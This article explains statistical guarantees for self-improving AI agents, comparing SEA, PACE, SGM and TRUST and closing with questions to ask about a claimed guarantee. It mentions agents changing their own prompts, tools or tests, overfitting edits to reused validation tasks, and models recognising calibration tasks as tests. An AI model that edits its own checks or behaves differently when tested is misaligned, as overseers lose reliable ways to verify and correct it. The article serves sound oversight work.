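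The tests share one error budget. If the total is 5%, the first test gets about 3.1%, the second 0.6% and the tenth 0.03%. These amounts never add up to more than 5%, however many edits the agent proposes. Later edits therefore need much stronger evidence, and the agent may stop changing altogether.

An edit can change the situations the agent encounters, so SEA subtracts a correction equal to the distance between the old and new score distributions multiplied by a sensitivity constant. The developer must choose this constant, and Sengupta acknowledges that there is no way to estimate it during operation with its own guarantee. He also says it is an open conjecture that the combined guarantees hold when the agent generates its own data.

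Even if the conjecture is true, a certificate for an edit guarantees only that the new version is not much worse than the old one on average. It doesn't limit how often a released answer is wrong. The permitted losses can also add up over many edits, as when an agent repeatedly replaces its answer.

Sengupta tested SEA on 52 problems from SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5.5 as the base model, the agent solved 29 problems with SEA's algorithms switched off and 34 with most of them on. The gate for harness edits was off in both runs because each round with it took about 90 minutes. In a separate run with only this gate on, the gate accepted no edits, so the agent kept the same configuration as in the first run, but it solved 36 problems. Two runs of the same configuration differed by seven problems, more than the apparent gain of five from the other algorithms. The experiments therefore do not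 show that certified edits help or that the certificates hold.

Other systems place different limits on bad edits:

- *PACE* (2026) limits the chance of wrongly accepting each edit. At a level of 5%, an agent that proposes 100 useless edits may accept five of them on average.
- *SGM* (2025), the system on which SEA's gate is based, limits the chance of accepting even one such edit during the whole process.
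- Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of accepted edits that are unacceptably worse than the version they replace. An agent that makes many good edits may then also make a few bad ones.

Gao and colleagues tested their method, TRUST, with two models on three benchmarks. When a simple rule accepted every edit with a higher validation score, 45.6% of the accepted edits made the agent worse on average. With TRUST, the figure was 2.8%.

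TRUST's guarantee can fail when validation tasks are reused. If the agent sees its results on a task and then proposes an edit, the edit may suit that task without being better in general. TRUST therefore requires a larger improvement on reused tasks, by a margin the developer sets with a constant β. The guarantee holds only if β is at least as large as the actual bias from reuse. With β = 0.02, a reused task counts in favour of an edit only if the edit raises the score by more than 4 percentage points minus the permitted loss. A developer can estimate the bias by testing accepted edits on fresh tasks, but this uses up the data that reuse was meant to save.

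Guarantees can also fail when an agent modifies itself. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) explains that guarantees covering every data distribution remain valid only if the set of predictors the agent can reach stays limited in complexity. Without such a limit, the agent can eventually find a version of itself that fits any fixed set of examples by chance.

A certificate also applies only to the versions that the developer tested. SGM makes this an explicit condition for adopting an edit. SEA treats its base model as frozen, but the developer may be unable to ensure this if another company hosts the model. After each accepted edit, the developer has to recalibrate any stopping threshold that was set using past runs.

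### Questions to ask about a claimed guarantee

- Which error does the bound limit, and how often does the system still release an answer or finish a run under it?
- Which versions of the model, tools and verifier produced the calibration runs, and are they still in use?
- Did the calibration tasks come from real use, and could the model have recognised them as tests?
- What is the maximum number of steps or attempts, and how much would the bound rise if each step were slightly miscalibrated?
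- How often does the verifier accept wrong answers among those that the search selected?
- What is the error rate for the kind of task that the user has, and how many past runs of that kind support it?
- Can the agent change its own prompts, tools or tests, and who recalibrates the stopping rule afterwards?
- Who grades a random sample of real runs, and what result would make them switch the system off?
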